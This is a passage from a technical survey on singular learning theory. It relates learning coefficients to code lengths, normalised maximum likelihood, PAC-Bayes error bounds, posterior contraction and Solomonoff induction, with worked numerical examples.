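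These figures include only the leading term. If K is the sum of the squares of 1,000 weights, each with a uniform prior between −1 and 1, the penalty without sampling noise is 500 log₂(4n/π), or 10,140 bits. The leading term is off by less than 2% in this case. Multiplying K by 100 leaves λ unchanged but adds 3,320 bits to the penalty.

### Assumptions and an approximate step

Some of the theorem's conditions, such as a compact parameter space and an analytic loss, come from singular learning theory. Urdshals and colleagues also assume finitely many possible outcomes, which they call a severe restriction made for ease of exposition. The lower bound δ on all probabilities makes the divergence behave like a squared distance.

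The true distribution must also lie in the model. Like the free energy formula, the theorem requires independent data, and Urdshals and colleagues call this requirement a severe weakness for applications to language. They work around it by treating each full context window as one data point. This fits how developers feed text to a model in pretraining, but it does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning.

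The proof is also inexact where it turns volumes into codewords. By Kraft's inequality, the code probabilities V*(ε)/Vol(W) must add up to at most 1. In the example with θ, the regions around neighbouring grid points meet end to end, so the sum is exactly 1. In higher dimensions, balls that cover a space must overlap, so the sum exceeds 1. Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the probabilities are only approximately right, and suggest that a careful choice of grid points can make the error small.

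A standard packing argument fixes this step. One can space the grid points so that no distribution lies in more than N₀ of the balls, where N₀ depends on δ and the number of outcomes but not on ε. Dividing every code probability by N₀ gives a valid code and lengthens the message by log N₀, which can be included in the bounded term.

For k outcomes, this argument allows N₀ to be as large as (1 + 2/√δ)^(k−1). With ten outcomes and δ = 0.01, that adds at most 40 bits. If each data point is a window of 2,048 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, k has more than 9,000 digits, and the bound is useless at any realistic n. The true constant may be far smaller, but the theorem only establishes a rate of growth and does not give a usable estimate of a language model's code length. Urdshals and colleagues test the connection by compressing the Pythia language models.

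### Known coefficients as code lengths

For some models, mathematicians have calculated λ or bounded it from above, and each value gives a leading term for the redundancy.

Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, discuss a mixture of two normal distributions with unknown means and an unknown mixing weight. If the data come from two distinct normals, λ = 3/2, as in a regular model with three parameters. If they come from a single normal, λ = 3/4. They simulated the evidence for sample sizes from 50 to 100, with 200 data sets for each size. The fitted slopes correspond to λ = 1.49 for two normals and 0.81 for one, so the theory is fairly accurate even for small samples.

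This is consistent with Rissanen's lower bound, because the single normals belong to the vanishing set of exceptions. It also means that λ jumps as the true distribution changes. Two normals with almost equal means have λ = 3/2, but a small sample from them looks like a sample from one normal. Drton and Plummer's criterion therefore averages over the possible values of λ, instead of estimating the true distribution and using its λ. The mixture code avoids the problem because the sender doesn't need to know λ.

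Yamazaki and Watanabe bound λ for Bayesian networks with hidden variables. Suppose ten observed yes–no variables have probabilities that depend on one hidden variable with five states, but two states would be enough. The model has 54 parameters, so d/2 = 27, while their bound is 13.5. The two needed states have 21 parameters, each of which adds ½ to the bound. Each of the three superfluous states adds 1, because its probability has to be below about 1/n. The state's other ten parameters then no longer affect the predictions, so they add nothing.

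In reduced-rank regression, the output is ABx plus Gaussian noise, where A and B are matrices. Miki Aoyagi and Watanabe found the exact coefficients. If both matrices are 10 × 10 and the true map is zero, λ = 37.5, compared with d/2 = 100. Setting B to zero makes AB zero but imposes 100 conditions. Fewer conditions are needed if A has rank 5, which takes 25, and B produces outputs only in the five directions that A maps to zero, which takes 50. The total is 75, and λ is half of that. *Blow-up Algorithm for Sum-of-Products Polynomials and Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2023) derives a general upper bound and compares it with the exact values for this model and for Poisson mixtures. In reduced-rank regression, the bound rises less steeply than d/2.

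*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) gives upper bounds on λ for networks with one hidden layer and a smooth activation function. For a network with one input, one output, 100 tanh hidden units and a true function of zero, the bound is λ ≤ 5, although the network has 200 weights. This bound can be explained by expanding the output in powers of the input x. If the 100 input weights are fairly small, all powers above the 19th are negligible, and the output weights only have to cancel the ten odd powers up to the 19th. Each of these ten conditions adds ½ to the bound. Keeping the input weights small also reduces the prior mass, but it loosens the ten conditions enough to offset this. With one input, the bound agrees with the known exact value. With more inputs it can be too high, and for the reduced-rank example it gives 50 instead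 of 37.5.

| Model | True distribution | d | λ | (d/2) log₂ n at n = 10⁶ | λ log₂ n at n = 10⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of two normals | two normals | 3 | 3/2 | 30 | 30 |
| Mixture of two normals | one normal | 3 | 3/4 | 30 | 15 |
| Hidden variable with five states | two states | 54 | at most 13.5 | 538 | at most 269 |
| Reduced-rank regression, 10 × 10 | zero map | 200 | 37.5 | 1,993 | 747 |
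| Network with 100 tanh units | zero function | 200 | 5 | 1,993 | 100 |

The table shows a saving only where the truth is simpler than the model allows. None of these values applies directly to a large trained network.

### The worst-case code

The mixture code depends on a prior. MDL theory also has a code that treats all distributions in the model alike, the normalised maximum likelihood (NML) code. It gives each data set a probability proportional to the highest probability that any distribution in the model assigns to it:

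p_NML(x) = max_w p(x | w) / Σ max_w p(x′ | w),

where the sum runs over all possible data sets x′. The regret of a code is its extra length over the best-fitting distribution in the model. Under NML the regret equals the logarithm of the denominator for every data set. Any other code gives at least one data set a lower probability and so has a larger regret there, which makes NML optimal in the worst case.

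For two tosses of a coin, the highest probabilities that any bias gives to 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 1, ¼, ¼ and 1. They add up to 5/2, so the regret is log₂(5/2), or about 1.3 bits, whatever the outcome.

In regular models, Rissanen showed in 1996 that the regret is

(d/2) log(n/2π) + log ∫ √(det I(w)) dw

up to a vanishing error. *Exact Calculation of Normalized Maximum Likelihood Code Length Using Fourier Analysis* (2018) lists among the conditions that the errors of the best-fitting parameters approach a normal distribution whose covariance is the inverse of I(w), divided by n. A singular Fisher matrix has no inverse. For the network with output w₁w₂x, det I(w) is zero everywhere, so the integral is zero and the formula gives minus infinity. *The Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Regular Non-Smooth Models* (2026) extends the formula to models with kinks, whose "singular set" contributes nothing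 to the integral. Despite the name, that result does not cover degenerate Fisher matrices.

Grünwald and Roos describe tractable approximations to NML for Gaussian mixtures and other models with hidden variables. But the general expansion they report for singular models, which is Watanabe's, is for the mixture code rather than NML.

A similar expansion for NML could not have λ log n as its leading term in general. NML depends only on the set of distributions in the model, not on how many parameters produce each one. The network with output w₁w₂²x therefore has the same NML code as the linear model θx, with a regret of about ½ log n for every data set. Under the mixture code, the regret is only about ¼ log n for data generated by the zero function. The mixture code can be shorter than NML for these data because it is longer for data generated by functions such as θ = 0.9.

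The same reasoning gives a lower bound for other singular models. The worst-case regret of any code is at least its redundancy averaged over true distributions drawn from the prior, and the mixture code minimises that average. For the mixture of two normals, almost all true distributions have λ = 3/2, so the NML regret grows at least as fast as (3/2) log n. When the data come from a single normal and the means are confined to a bounded range, the maximum log-likelihood exceeds that of the true distribution by only a bounded amount. NML then has at least twice the redundancy of the Bayesian mixture code, to leading order.

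The worst-case (NML) code does not compress the labels when a network is large enough to fit any labelling. Suppose that, for each possible labelling of n images, some setting of the weights gives that labelling a probability near 1. With two classes there are 2ⁿ labellings, so the NML denominator, which sums their highest probabilities, is about 2ⁿ. The code therefore uses about one bit per label, as it would without a model.

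### A measure for overparameterised linear models

*Revisiting minimum description length complexity in overparameterized models* (Dwivedi, Singh and colleagues, 2020) starts from the same difficulty in linear regression. When there are more parameters than data points (d > n), a linear model can usually fit any outputs exactly. The denominator of NML is then infinite, because it integrates a constant over an unbounded space. Restricting the outputs to a bounded region makes the integral finite, but the complexity then depends only on the size of the region.

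Dwivedi and colleagues instead multiply each likelihood by a factor that falls as the weights grow, as in ridge regression, which penalises large weights. Each choice of penalties gives a valid code. They choose the penalties with the smallest average redundancy and add to that redundancy the number of bits needed to describe the penalties. They call the total, divided by n, MDL-COMP.

The smallest total redundancy is ½ Σ log(1 + sᵢ), summed over at most n directions. Here sᵢ is the signal-to-noise ratio in the i-th principal direction of the inputs, which is the squared true weight times the spread of the data in that direction, divided by the noise variance. A direction with sᵢ = 10,000 contributes 4.6 nats and one with sᵢ = 0.01 contributes 0.005. The prediction error on the training inputs is at most a constant times the noise variance times the redundancy per data point. This bound is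 a finite-n counterpart to the link between λ log n and λ/n. For random Gaussian inputs, MDL-COMP grows linearly with d up to d = n, and only like log d beyond that.

This measure and the learning coefficient λ can give different complexities for the same model. In a regular linear regression, λ is always d/2, but the smallest ridge redundancy is zero if all the true weights are zero, because the penalties are chosen with knowledge of those weights. The bits that describe the penalties are meant to account for that knowledge, but their number depends on the encoding, and in Dwivedi and colleagues' encoding it grows as the signal weakens. They also leave out the bits needed to state the penalties to a fixed precision, which would add a term of order log n per data point once d exceeds n. Their theorems cover linear models and kernel methods, so the code-length results for neural networks themselves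 are still those based on λ.

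## Prior mass in PAC-Bayes bounds and posterior contraction

The prior mass of good parameters limits how long a code for the data has to be, and it also limits how badly a model predicts new data. PAC-Bayes theory gives precise bounds on this prediction error for a finite number of data points. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and a PAC bound holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, over the random draw of the training data. PAC-Bayes bounds apply to predictors drawn at random from a distribution over parameters, such as a Bayesian posterior.

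### From code lengths to error bounds

Suppose the loss on each data point lies between 0 and 1, as it does when the loss counts classification errors. Let R(w) be the average loss of parameter w on new data and r(w) its average loss on the n training points. For a parameter chosen before seeing the data, the two usually differ by no more than about 1/√n. But training selects w for its low r(w), so a guarantee has to cover every parameter that training might have selected. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, shows that with probability at least 1 − δ, all of M candidates satisfy

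R(w) ≤ r(w) + √(log(M/δ)/2n).

Here log M is the length in nats of a code that gives every candidate the same length. PAC-Bayes bounds replace it with a divergence that also works for continuous parameters. Let π be a prior chosen before seeing the data and ρ any distribution over parameters, which may depend on the data. Write R(ρ) and r(ρ) for the average losses of parameters drawn from ρ. David McAllester's bound is

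R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + √((D(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) + (5/2) log n + 8)/(2n − 1)),

with probability at least 1 − δ, for all ρ at once. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(ρ‖π) measures how far ρ has moved from the prior. If ρ puts all its probability on one candidate from a list, D(ρ‖π) is −log π(w), the candidate's code length under the prior. The term log(1/δ) is the price of confidence, and the remaining terms are a small correction.

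The proof of a close relative of this bound is short. For a fixed w, Hoeffding's inequality for averages of bounded independent quantities implies that exp(β(R(w) − r(w))) has a mean of at most exp(β²/8n), for any β > 0. The same limit holds after averaging over the prior, because the prior does not depend on the data. For any function h, the average of h under ρ is at most D(ρ‖π) plus the logarithm of the average of e^h under π. A distribution close to the prior therefore cannot concentrate on the few parameters whose training loss is misleadingly low. Finally, a positive quantity with mean at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. Together these steps give

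R(ρ) ≤ r(ρ) + β/8n + (D(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ))/β,

and the best choice of β produces a square root like McAllester's.

Alquier considers a network with 1,000,100 weights, each +1 or −1, trained on 10,000 images. Under a uniform prior, specifying one setting takes 1,000,100 bits, so the bound on the error rate exceeds 1 and is vacuous. But if a share 2^(−1000) of all settings classifies every training image correctly, and ρ is uniform over those settings, then D(ρ‖π) is only 693 nats, and McAllester's bound with δ = 0.05 limits the error rate to 19%. A sharper bound, which *Dimension-Free PAC-Bayes Generalization for Deep Neural Networks via Dirichlet Processes* (2026) restates, lowers this to 7%, because without training errors it shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Both bounds depend on the share of settings that work. Researchers have used related ideas to compute non-vacuous bounds for some real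 networks.

### A faster bound from the volume law

The square root is avoidable even when the best parameter, w₀, makes errors. Catoni's *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification* (2007) develops bounds that compare each parameter w with w₀. These bounds give faster rates if the mean squared difference in loss between w and w₀ is at most a constant times the excess loss K(w). This condition has the same form as Watanabe's condition of relatively finite variance, and it likewise keeps the noise in the total training loss in proportion to √(nK(w)). Any parameter whose excess loss is well above 1/n can therefore be detected from the data. Without the condition, the noise can be of order √n, and an excess loss of up to about 1/√n can go undetected.

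Alquier gives a version for the Gibbs posterior, whose density is proportional to π(w) exp(−nr(w)/κ). The constant κ depends on the range of the loss and on the variance condition. With the log loss and κ = 1, this would be the ordinary Bayesian posterior, while a larger κ gives the data less weight. Averaged over training sets, the excess loss of a draw from the Gibbs posterior is at most

2 min over ρ of { K(ρ) + κD(ρ‖π)/n }.

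To use the volume law, take ρ to be the prior restricted to the parameters with K(w) ≤ ε. On that set, the density of ρ is 1/V(ε) times that of the prior, so

D(ρ‖π) = −log V(ε) ≈ λ log(1/ε).

The excess loss of this ρ is at most ε by definition. Nobody can sample from ρ, because K is unknown, so it serves only as a comparison. The bound uses the minimum over all distributions, so the value at this ρ also limits the Gibbs posterior's error. With ε = 1/n, the expression in braces is about (1 + κλ log n)/n, which gives an error bound of order (λ log n)/n.

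For λ = 100, n = 10⁶ and κ = 1, (λ log n)/n is about 0.0014 nats, roughly 14 times Watanabe's average for Bayesian prediction, λ/n, which is 0.0001 nats. Watanabe's figure is for predictions averaged over the posterior, whereas the bound is for single draws. In a regular model, this difference explains only a factor of 2, because single draws from the Bayesian posterior have an average excess loss of d/n, or 2λ/n. With the same divergence, McAllester's square root is about 0.026, on a loss scaled to run from 0 to 1.

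At a given n, the ρ that gives the lowest bound may not be concentrated near the parameters with the lowest loss. In the earlier comparison, A had an excess loss of 0.001 and a coefficient of 10, while B had no excess loss and a coefficient of 50. With 10,000 data points, the leading terms in braces come to 0.010 for a ρ around A and 0.046 for a ρ around B. The bound can therefore be much lower than the coefficient of B, the exact solution, suggests.

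These bounds contain no term for how a network computes its outputs. A lookup table and a short rule get the same guarantee if the parameters that implement them have the same prior mass and the same loss. The bounds are also only upper limits, so a correct algorithm with very little prior mass may still predict perfectly.

### Where the extra logarithm comes from

Halving the tolerance ε multiplies the prior mass by about 2^(−λ), which adds λ bits to −log₂ V(ε). Reducing the tolerance from 1 to 10⁻⁶ takes about 20 halvings, which add about 2,000 bits if λ = 100. The bound includes this total divided by n.

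The same explanation follows from coding, because the mixture code's prediction error averages (λ log n)/n over all n points but is λ/n at the last point. With a million points, the first thousand account for half of the total error.

The logarithm disappears if the comparison starts from a prior concentrated near the best parameters. For example, the divergence from the prior restricted to K ≤ 2/n to the prior restricted to K ≤ 1/n is only λ log 2, or 69 nats for λ = 100. Catoni's localised prior concentrates the prior smoothly by multiplying π(w) by exp(−βK(w)) and rescaling. It depends on the unknown true distribution but not on the sample, so the proof remains valid. The learning algorithm still uses the original prior.

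With β = n/4κ, Alquier's localised bound on the average excess loss is

min over ρ of { 3K(ρ) + 4κD(ρ‖π_β)/n },

where π_β is the localised prior. Choosing ρ = π_β makes the divergence zero and leaves three times the average excess loss under π_β. By the calculation behind the LLC estimate, this average is about λ/β, or 4κλ/n. The bound is therefore about 12κλ/n, without a logarithm. *Risk bounds in linear regression through PAC-Bayesian truncation* (2009) uses localisation to improve the rate for linear regression from (d log n)/n to d/n.

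Localising the bound makes its constant larger. For λ = 100, n = 10⁶ and κ = 1, the localised bound is 0.0012, while the earlier bound, including its factor of 2 and with the best tolerance ε = λ/n, is 0.0020. With fewer than about 150λ data points, the earlier bound is smaller. Catoni warns that the most sophisticated bounds are usually better only asymptotically, and advises practitioners with complex data to try the simplest ones first.

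### Posterior contraction

Bayesian statisticians reached similar rates by asking how fast the posterior concentrates near the truth. A posterior contracts at rate εₙ if the total probability it assigns to distributions further than a constant times εₙ from the true one tends to zero. The distance is usually the Hellinger distance, whose square is comparable to the Kullback–Leibler divergence when the ratio of the two distributions is bounded. Excess loss therefore corresponds to εₙ².

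In 2000 Subhashis Ghosal, Jayanta Ghosh and Aad van der Vaart gave general conditions for contraction. Their prior-mass condition requires a prior mass of at least exp(−Cnεₙ²), for some constant C, on the distributions p for which the log ratio of the true distribution to p has mean and mean square both at most εₙ². Each of these distributions fits the n points worse than the true distribution by only about nεₙ² nats on average, so together they contribute at least about exp(−(C + 1)nεₙ²) to the evidence relative to the true distribution. A distribution at distance Mεₙ fits worse by about M²nεₙ² nats. For large M, such distributions have a negligible share of the posterior.

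The volume law shows which rates satisfy this condition. If the mean square of the log ratio is at most a constant times K, the condition reduces, up to constants, to

λ log(1/εₙ²) ≤ Cnεₙ².

Setting εₙ² = (λ log n)/n makes nεₙ² equal to λ log n. The left-hand side is then λ log n − λ log(λ log n), which is less than nεₙ² once λ log n exceeds 1. The squared rate is therefore (λ log n)/n, as in the PAC-Bayes bound. Setting εₙ² = a/n for a constant a would fail, because the left-hand side grows with log n while nεₙ² stays constant. Alquier states a version of the prior-mass condition as a power law, V(ε) ≥ (ε/c)^λ for small ε. The volume law implies this condition, since a multiplicity above 1 only increases the mass.

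Besides its condition on prior mass, Ghosal, Ghosh and van der Vaart's theorem requires a limit on the number of balls of radius εₙ needed to cover the model, so that chance cannot make one of many bad distributions fit well. In a model with d parameters, this number can grow like n^(d/2). For a fixed model, the squared rate is still of order (log n)/n, but its constant then depends on d as well as λ. The PAC-Bayes argument for Gibbs posteriors does not count balls, so it can give a bound in terms of λ alone, apart from constants.

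### Explicit bounds for singular models

Bhattacharya, Pati and Plummer (2020), in *Evidence bounds in singular models*, rederive the behaviour of the evidence with elementary probability. They start from Hironaka's coordinates, in which K and the prior density are products of powers with exponents 2k_j and h_j. Under this prior, −log K is a sum of independent exponential variables with rates (h_j+1)/(2k_j), and V(ε) is the probability that this sum exceeds log(1/ε). The variable with the smallest rate has the longest tail, so this rate is the exponent λ. If m variables share it, their sum has a gamma distribution, whose tail contributes the factor (log 1/ε)^(m−1). For K = w₁²w₂⁴, the rates are 1/2 and 1/4, and V(ε) is exactly 2ε^(1/4) − ε^(1/2), as found earlier.

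Without sampling noise, they show that the evidence lies between two constant multiples of n^(−λ)(log n)^(m−1). The constants do not depend on n, but the theorem does not give their values. With sampling noise, and when all the rates are equal, they obtain the same leading term multiplied by a random factor.

Bhattacharya and colleagues also study mean-field approximations, which replace the posterior with a distribution whose coordinates are independent. These approximations minimise nK(ρ) + D(ρ‖π), which is n times the expression in the PAC-Bayes bound when κ = 1. They prove that the minimum is at most λ log n plus a constant. For K = w₁²w₂², for example, letting w₁ vary freely and confining w₂ to a range of about 1/√n gives a value of ½ log n, or 6.9 nats for a million data points. This distribution covers only one arm of the cross where K = 0, so it misses the reduction of log log n,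 which is 2.6 nats here. The result applies in Hironaka's coordinates, which nobody knows for large networks.

Wang and Yang (2026), in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*, prove a bound that contains λ explicitly. Their Gibbs posterior is proportional to φ(w) exp(−ωnr(w)), where ω sets the weight of the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average excess loss is at most

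2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) × [λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀].

Here L comes from a condition on the exponential moments of the loss, and C₀ does not depend on n. A standard PAC-Bayes argument would leave the training loss inside the evidence integral, where the volume law does not apply directly. Wang and Yang use the moment condition twice, first to bound the average loss by the training loss and then to bound the training loss by the average loss, so that the resulting integral contains only K.

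For the log loss near a true distribution in the model, the log ratio's variance is about twice its mean, so L must be at least 2. The theorem requires ω < 2/L, so it does not cover the ordinary Bayesian posterior, which has ω = 1. The best case is L = 2 and ω = 1/2, which makes the factor in front 8/n. For λ = 100 and n = 10⁶, the leading term is then 0.011 nats, about a hundred times λ/n.

Wang and Yang apply the theorem to ReLU networks trained with the squared loss. If a smaller ReLU network produces the true function, λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest such network. For example, if the smallest network has ten inputs, five hidden units and one output, it has 61 parameters, so λ ≤ 30.5 even if the trained network has 1,000 hidden units and 12,001 parameters.

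The superfluous units can still affect C₀. One way to produce the true function is to make the other 995 units inactive on every input. If a tenth of the prior mass for each unit makes it inactive, this requirement contributes 995 log 10, or about 2,290 nats, to the negative log prior mass. For a million data points, the leading term, 30.5 log n, is only 421 nats. Other arrangements of the units may have more prior mass, so the constant could be smaller, but the theorem does not rule out a constant larger than the leading term.

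Their other example, matrix completion, has the same problem. The task is to recover a low-rank matrix from noisy observations of its entries, using a product UV of two narrow matrices. For a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 2 and an inner dimension of 10, their formula gives λ = 582, compared with d/2 = 1,000. With 100,000 observations, λ log n is about 6,700 nats. Their upper bound on the constant contains a term that grows like the product of the squared inner dimension, the sum of the outer dimensions and a logarithm. That product is about 200,000 here, before multiplying by an unspecified factor.

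### Unbounded losses, the choice of prior and local volumes

McAllester's bound requires a bounded loss, but the log loss is unbounded because a model can assign an outcome a probability close to zero. Mixing the predictions with a uniform distribution fixes this. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a uniform weight of 1% limits the loss to 15.4 nats per token and raises the loss on any token by at most 0.01 nats. But κ is at least as large as the range of the loss, so the fast bound becomes at least 15 times weaker than with κ = 1.

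Instead of assuming boundedness, one can assume a condition on exponential moments, as Wang and Yang do. For binary classification, they verify their condition near the true function by assuming that each label has a probability of at least τ for every input, which excludes noise-free labels. They obtain L = 8/(τ(1 − τ)), which is about 810 for τ = 0.01. For λ = 100 and n = 10⁶, the leading term is then about 4.5 nats even with the best ω, far more than the loss of 0.69 nats from giving each label a probability of 1/2.

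Alquier also reports a bound that needs only a finite variance, but it replaces the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the chi-square divergence. For the restricted prior, the bound then depends on 1/V(ε) instead of log(1/V(ε)). Minimising over ε gives an error that falls only as n^(−1/(λ+2)). For λ = 100, a million data points would reduce this error by about 13%.

The prior must also not depend on the training sample. Otherwise one could set π = ρ after training, making the divergence zero even for a network that had memorised random labels. One can instead split the sample, using one part to choose the prior and the other to compute the bound. Trying a limited number of priors or architectures is also allowed if the bound accounts for it, and this adds little to the divergence. For example, spreading the prior evenly over 1,000 architectures adds log 1,000, or 6.9 nats. Localised priors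 meet the requirement in theory because they depend only on the true distribution. To compute a bound from data, one can use a result by Catoni, described in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), which bounds the divergence from a localised prior by a divergence from its counterpart based on the training loss.

The theorems above also assume independent data, although Lucius Bushnaq has proved a related bound without that assumption. The theorems apply to networks drawn at random from a distribution, whereas engineers use one trained network. In a continuous parameter space, concentrating the distribution on that one network makes its divergence from the prior infinite. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) therefore bounds the loss of the network at the mean of ρ by adding a penalty for the difference between that network and random draws around it.

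A low local learning coefficient (LLC) does not by itself give a useful bound for a trained network. The LLC describes only a neighbourhood of w*, but the divergence also includes the negative log of that neighbourhood's prior mass, which the sampling estimate of the LLC does not measure. If the neighbourhood confines each of a million weights to half its prior range, this term is 693,000 nats. With a million data points, it adds 0.69 nats per point, compared with 0.0014 for the λ log n term when λ = 100.

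## Theorems linking Bayesian learning to a prior over programs

A Bayesian learner can average over computer programs instead of network parameters. Ray Solomonoff proposed this in 1964. With programs, the complexity penalty is program length, and recent theorems compare it with the penalty that comes from parameter volume.

### The Solomonoff distribution

A monotone machine reads its input in one direction and writes its output in one direction, so it can never take back a bit. It may also run forever. Suppose a universal machine of this kind receives fair coin tosses as its input. The Solomonoff distribution M(x) is the probability that its output begins with x, which equals

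M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)).

The sum is over the minimal programs p for x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program p is minimal for x if p is exactly the input the machine has read when it writes the last bit of x. A 100-bit program contributes 2^(−100), about a million times as much as a 120-bit program.

*From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives this preference for short programs from a uniform prior. Suppose every string of 1,000 bits is equally likely. If a program needs 100 bits, the other 900 can take any values without affecting the output. The program then accounts for 2⁹⁰⁰ of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, a share of 2^(−100), while a 200-bit program has a share of 2^(−200). The unused bits are the discrete counterpart of weights that do not affect the loss.

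M predicts almost as well as any other machine. Let T be a machine whose code has ℓ(T) bits, and let P_T(x) be the probability that its output begins with x when its input is random. A random input to the universal machine begins with the code of T with probability 2^(−ℓ(T)), and the machine then behaves like T. Therefore

−log₂ M(x) ≤ −log₂ P_T(x) + ℓ(T).

For example, a short program can turn fair coin tosses into tosses that show 1 with probability 1/5. If its code is 200 bits long, M encodes the earlier sequence of 10,000 bits in at most 7,219 + 200 bits. A machine that prints only zeros will predict a sequence of zeros better than M, as *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out, but its total advantage cannot exceed the length of its code.

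No program can compute M. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives an argument for this that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, a program can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most 1/2. The sequence is computable, yet the predictor loses at least one bit on every symbol, so it cannot match the program that generates the sequence.

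Sterkenburg also doubts that this theory justifies a preference for simplicity. M's guarantee holds because every machine gets some positive weight, and any other set of positive weights would give a similar guarantee. The same family of distributions arises if the universal machines receive biased coin tosses, although a program's weight then depends on more than its length. The choice of universal machine matters for M as it does for Kolmogorov complexity. Someone who chooses two machines after seeing a sequence can make the ratio between their values of M for that sequence arbitrarily large.

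### A machine that samples parameters

The sum that defines M runs over a countable list of programs, whereas the evidence of a neural network is an integral over continuous weights. Troiani and Murfet connect the two by approximating the integral with sums. Their theorem covers models whose outcomes are strings of a fixed number of bits. The outcome probabilities and the prior mass of any small cube of parameters must be computable. Every outcome must have probability at least some η > 0, and the probabilities must change by at most a constant times the change in the parameters.

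For each such model, one can construct a single machine that uses its random input to draw a parameter from the prior and then sample data from that parameter's distribution. A real-valued parameter has infinitely many digits, so the machine determines it gradually. It starts with a cube that contains the parameter space. Before writing data point t, it halves its current cell along every axis and moves to one of the smaller cells at random, with probabilities proportional to their prior masses. It repeats this until the log-probability of any outcome varies by at most 1/t² within the cell. It then samples data point t from the distribution at the cell's centre.

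In Troiani and Murfet's example, each data point is one bit, the two weights lie between 0 and 1, and the probability of a 1 is (4 + w₁ + w₂)/16. The machine samples the first bit using the weights at the centre of the square, where this probability is 5/16. It chooses a quadrant for the second bit, then divides that quadrant twice for the third, which gives a cell with sides of 1/8 that is also small enough for the fourth. By the thousandth bit, the sides have shrunk to 2^(−19).

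To compare the machine with the evidence Zₙ, let w be any parameter in the cell reached at data point n. The centre used for an earlier point t lies in the same earlier cell as w, so their log-probabilities for that point differ by at most 1/t². The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is π²/6, so the total difference never exceeds 1.65 nats, however large n is. Averaging over the cells according to their prior mass gives

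e^(−π²/6) Zₙ ≤ P(data) ≤ e^(π²/6) Zₙ,

where P(data) is the probability that the machine's output begins with the data. The factor e^(π²/6) is about 5.2, or 2.4 bits.

With a fixed grid of parameters, the difference could grow in proportion to n. A separate machine for each n would need n in its code, whose length would then grow with n. Because the cells keep shrinking, one machine works for every n, and M's guarantee gives

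−log M(data) ≤ −log Zₙ + ℓ log 2 + π²/6,

where ℓ is the length of the machine's code in bits. This inequality holds for every data set, whether or not the data points are independent. If they are independent and Watanabe's other conditions hold, his free energy formula gives

−log M(data) ≤ nLₙ(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a bounded term.

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter had already discussed the step from the evidence to M for regular models. Troiani and Murfet prove this step without requiring an invertible Fisher information matrix.

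The constant ℓ is the length of the code that describes the model. This code contains a program for the outcome probabilities, a program for the prior masses and a few numbers. For a neural network with a uniform prior, it is little more than a definition of the architecture, so it can be short even if the network has a billion weights. However, the bounded term also includes the bounded term from the free energy formula, which may be much larger than ℓ.

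Any input that leads the machine to a particular cell is much longer than λ log n. Specifying a cell takes about 2 log₂ n bits per parameter, or 2d log₂ n bits in total, which is four times the penalty of a regular model. But the cells that predict the data nearly as well as the best parameter together hold roughly n^(−λ) of the prior mass, and M adds up the contributions of all of them. The two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues, which inspired the machine, achieves the same λ log n penalty by assigning short codewords to large regions.

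Max Hennick and Matthias Dellago (2026) used a similar subdivision to characterise λ itself. Troiani and Murfet describe their construction as a tree in which each cell branches into the smaller cells it contains. For a threshold t, Hennick and Dellago remove every cell that contains no parameter with excess loss K(w) below t, along with its descendants. The infinite branches that remain have the same prior mass as the parameters with K(w) < t, and λ is the exponent with which this mass shrinks as t goes to zero.

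### When a short program gives a tighter bound

Troiani and Murfet's theorem is only an upper bound. M includes every program, and some other program may do better than the sampling machine. In particular, suppose that the best distribution in the model is computable and has a Kolmogorov complexity of C bits. A machine that samples directly from it then gives

−log₂ M(data) ≤ (nLₙ(w₀)/log 2) + C,

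up to a constant that does not depend on the distribution or the data. This penalty does not grow with n. Apart from the cost of describing the model, the λ log n bound is therefore tighter only while λ log₂ n is below C.

If C = 10,000 bits and λ = 100, the penalty λ log₂ n is 1,993 bits for a million data points, so the learning coefficient gives a much tighter bound than C. The two penalties are equal when 100 log₂ n = 10,000, which gives n = 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, far beyond the size of any data set. If describing the model adds 2,000 bits to λ log₂ n, the penalties are equal when n is about 10²⁴.

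For a very simple distribution, the direct program can be better at every n. One example is the network with output w₁w₂²x plus noise, with the output rounded to finitely many values so that the theorem applies. The zero function has λ = 1/4, so λ log₂ n is only 5 bits for a million data points. But the sampling machine also needs a description of the network and its prior. The direct program only has to sample the noise, so it is probably shorter.

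At the other extreme, most real-valued parameters have no finite description, because there are only countably many programs. If the best distribution is not computable, C is infinite and the direct program gives no bound. Rissanen's lower bound applies to M as it does to any code, so in regular models M's redundancy is at least about (d/2) log n for almost all parameters. The exceptions include computable distributions and the degenerate distributions of a singular model with λ below d/2. For these, the theorem does not show that M's redundancy is close to λ log n.

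The redundancy is unlikely to be far below zero. If the data come from a distribution q, the ratio M(data)/q(data) averages at most 1, so the probability that M encodes the data in at least k fewer bits than q does is at most 2^(−k). When the model contains q, the redundancy thus lies between roughly zero and the smaller of the two upper bounds. If λ and the bounded term are both small, M must assign the data a high probability. M may also do so when λ is large, because q may have a short program.

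### A bound for data that are not independent

Singular learning theory usually assumes that training and test data come from the same distribution, so it gives no guarantee for a network trained to recognise animals in outdoor photographs and then given indoor ones. Bushnaq derives a bound that still applies, because it assumes nothing about where the inputs come from. The learner sees one input at a time, predicts its binary label and is then shown the correct label. Each label may be random, but its probabilities must depend only on its input.

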